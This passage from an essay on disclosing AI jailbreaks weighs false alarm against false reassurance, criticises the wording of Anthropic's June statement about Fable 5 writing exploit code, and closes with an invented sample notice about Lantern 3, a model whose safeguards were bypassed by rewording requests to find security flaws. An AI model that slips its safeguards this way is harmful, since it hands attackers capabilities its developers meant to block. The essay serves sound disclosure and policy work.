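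Alarm may also discourage people from reporting jailbreaks. A researcher who saw every customer lose access to a model because of one report has a reason to keep the next finding private, particularly if colleagues rely on that model. Hewlett-Packard's withdrawal from the 2015 phone-hacking contest was a similar case. Nobody has counted the reports that researchers withheld after June 2026. Pliny withheld a technique in July, but his reasons may have been unrelated to the order.

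A developer's calm wording can do as much damage as alarming wording if it hides a serious finding. Many of the soothing phrases in Anthropic's June statement could also describe a dangerous jailbreak. At the hypothetical school, a trick that reveals one answer from this term's chemistry exam is "narrow" and "non-universal", but it still ruins the exam. "Potential" adds doubt without giving a reason for it. The useful part of the statement was the claim that other public models could find the same flaws, because outsiders could in principle check it. Anthropic also waited until June 30 to disclose that Fable 5 had written code demonstrating an exploit.

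False reassurance is harder to correct than false alarm. Programmers who lose a tool notice at once and complain, and dozens of security specialists signed a letter within days of the order. But people put at risk by a jailbreak that was rated too low don't know about it, so nobody complains until someone gets hurt. This strengthens the case for having outsiders grade jailbreaks, especially in biology.

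### What an accurate notice would contain

Officials can describe this risk plainly. GAO's *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025) states that even with safeguards, "no current generative AI systems are immune to such misuse". This statement is true and calm, but too general to help anyone judge a particular jailbreak.

A notice about one jailbreak should identify the model and version and describe what people obtained, without explaining how they obtained it. It should compare that output with what other tools provide, and report how often the technique worked, whether anyone misused it, and who checked the findings. It should also cover how well the patch works against variants, how many more harmless requests it blocks, and when to expect an update. The developer should acknowledge anything it does not know. A notice that includes these facts does not need the words "emergency" or "minor".

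The company, model and figures in this example are invented.

> **Lantern 3 (online version): notice of a safeguard bypass, May 14**
>
> On May 11 an outside researcher showed us that rewording a request could get Lantern 3 to find security flaws in code supplied by the user, which our safeguards should block for unverified accounts. The technique does not alter the model or give anyone access to customers' data. We tried it on 40 programs, and it worked on 31. Lantern 3 found 12 flaws that two other public models missed, so an attacker could gain something new. It wrote no working attacks in our tests, but we have not yet tested longer tasks. We searched 30 days of records and found four other accounts using similar wording. Two belong to security firms doing authorised work. We have suspended the other two and do not yet know whether they caused harm. A new filter blocks 96% of the 500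 variations we tried, so some attempts will still succeed. It also wrongly blocks about 2% of ordinary coding requests, up from 1%. The national AI testing institute has repeated our main result and has the full report. Customers do not need to do anything. We will update this notice by May 28.
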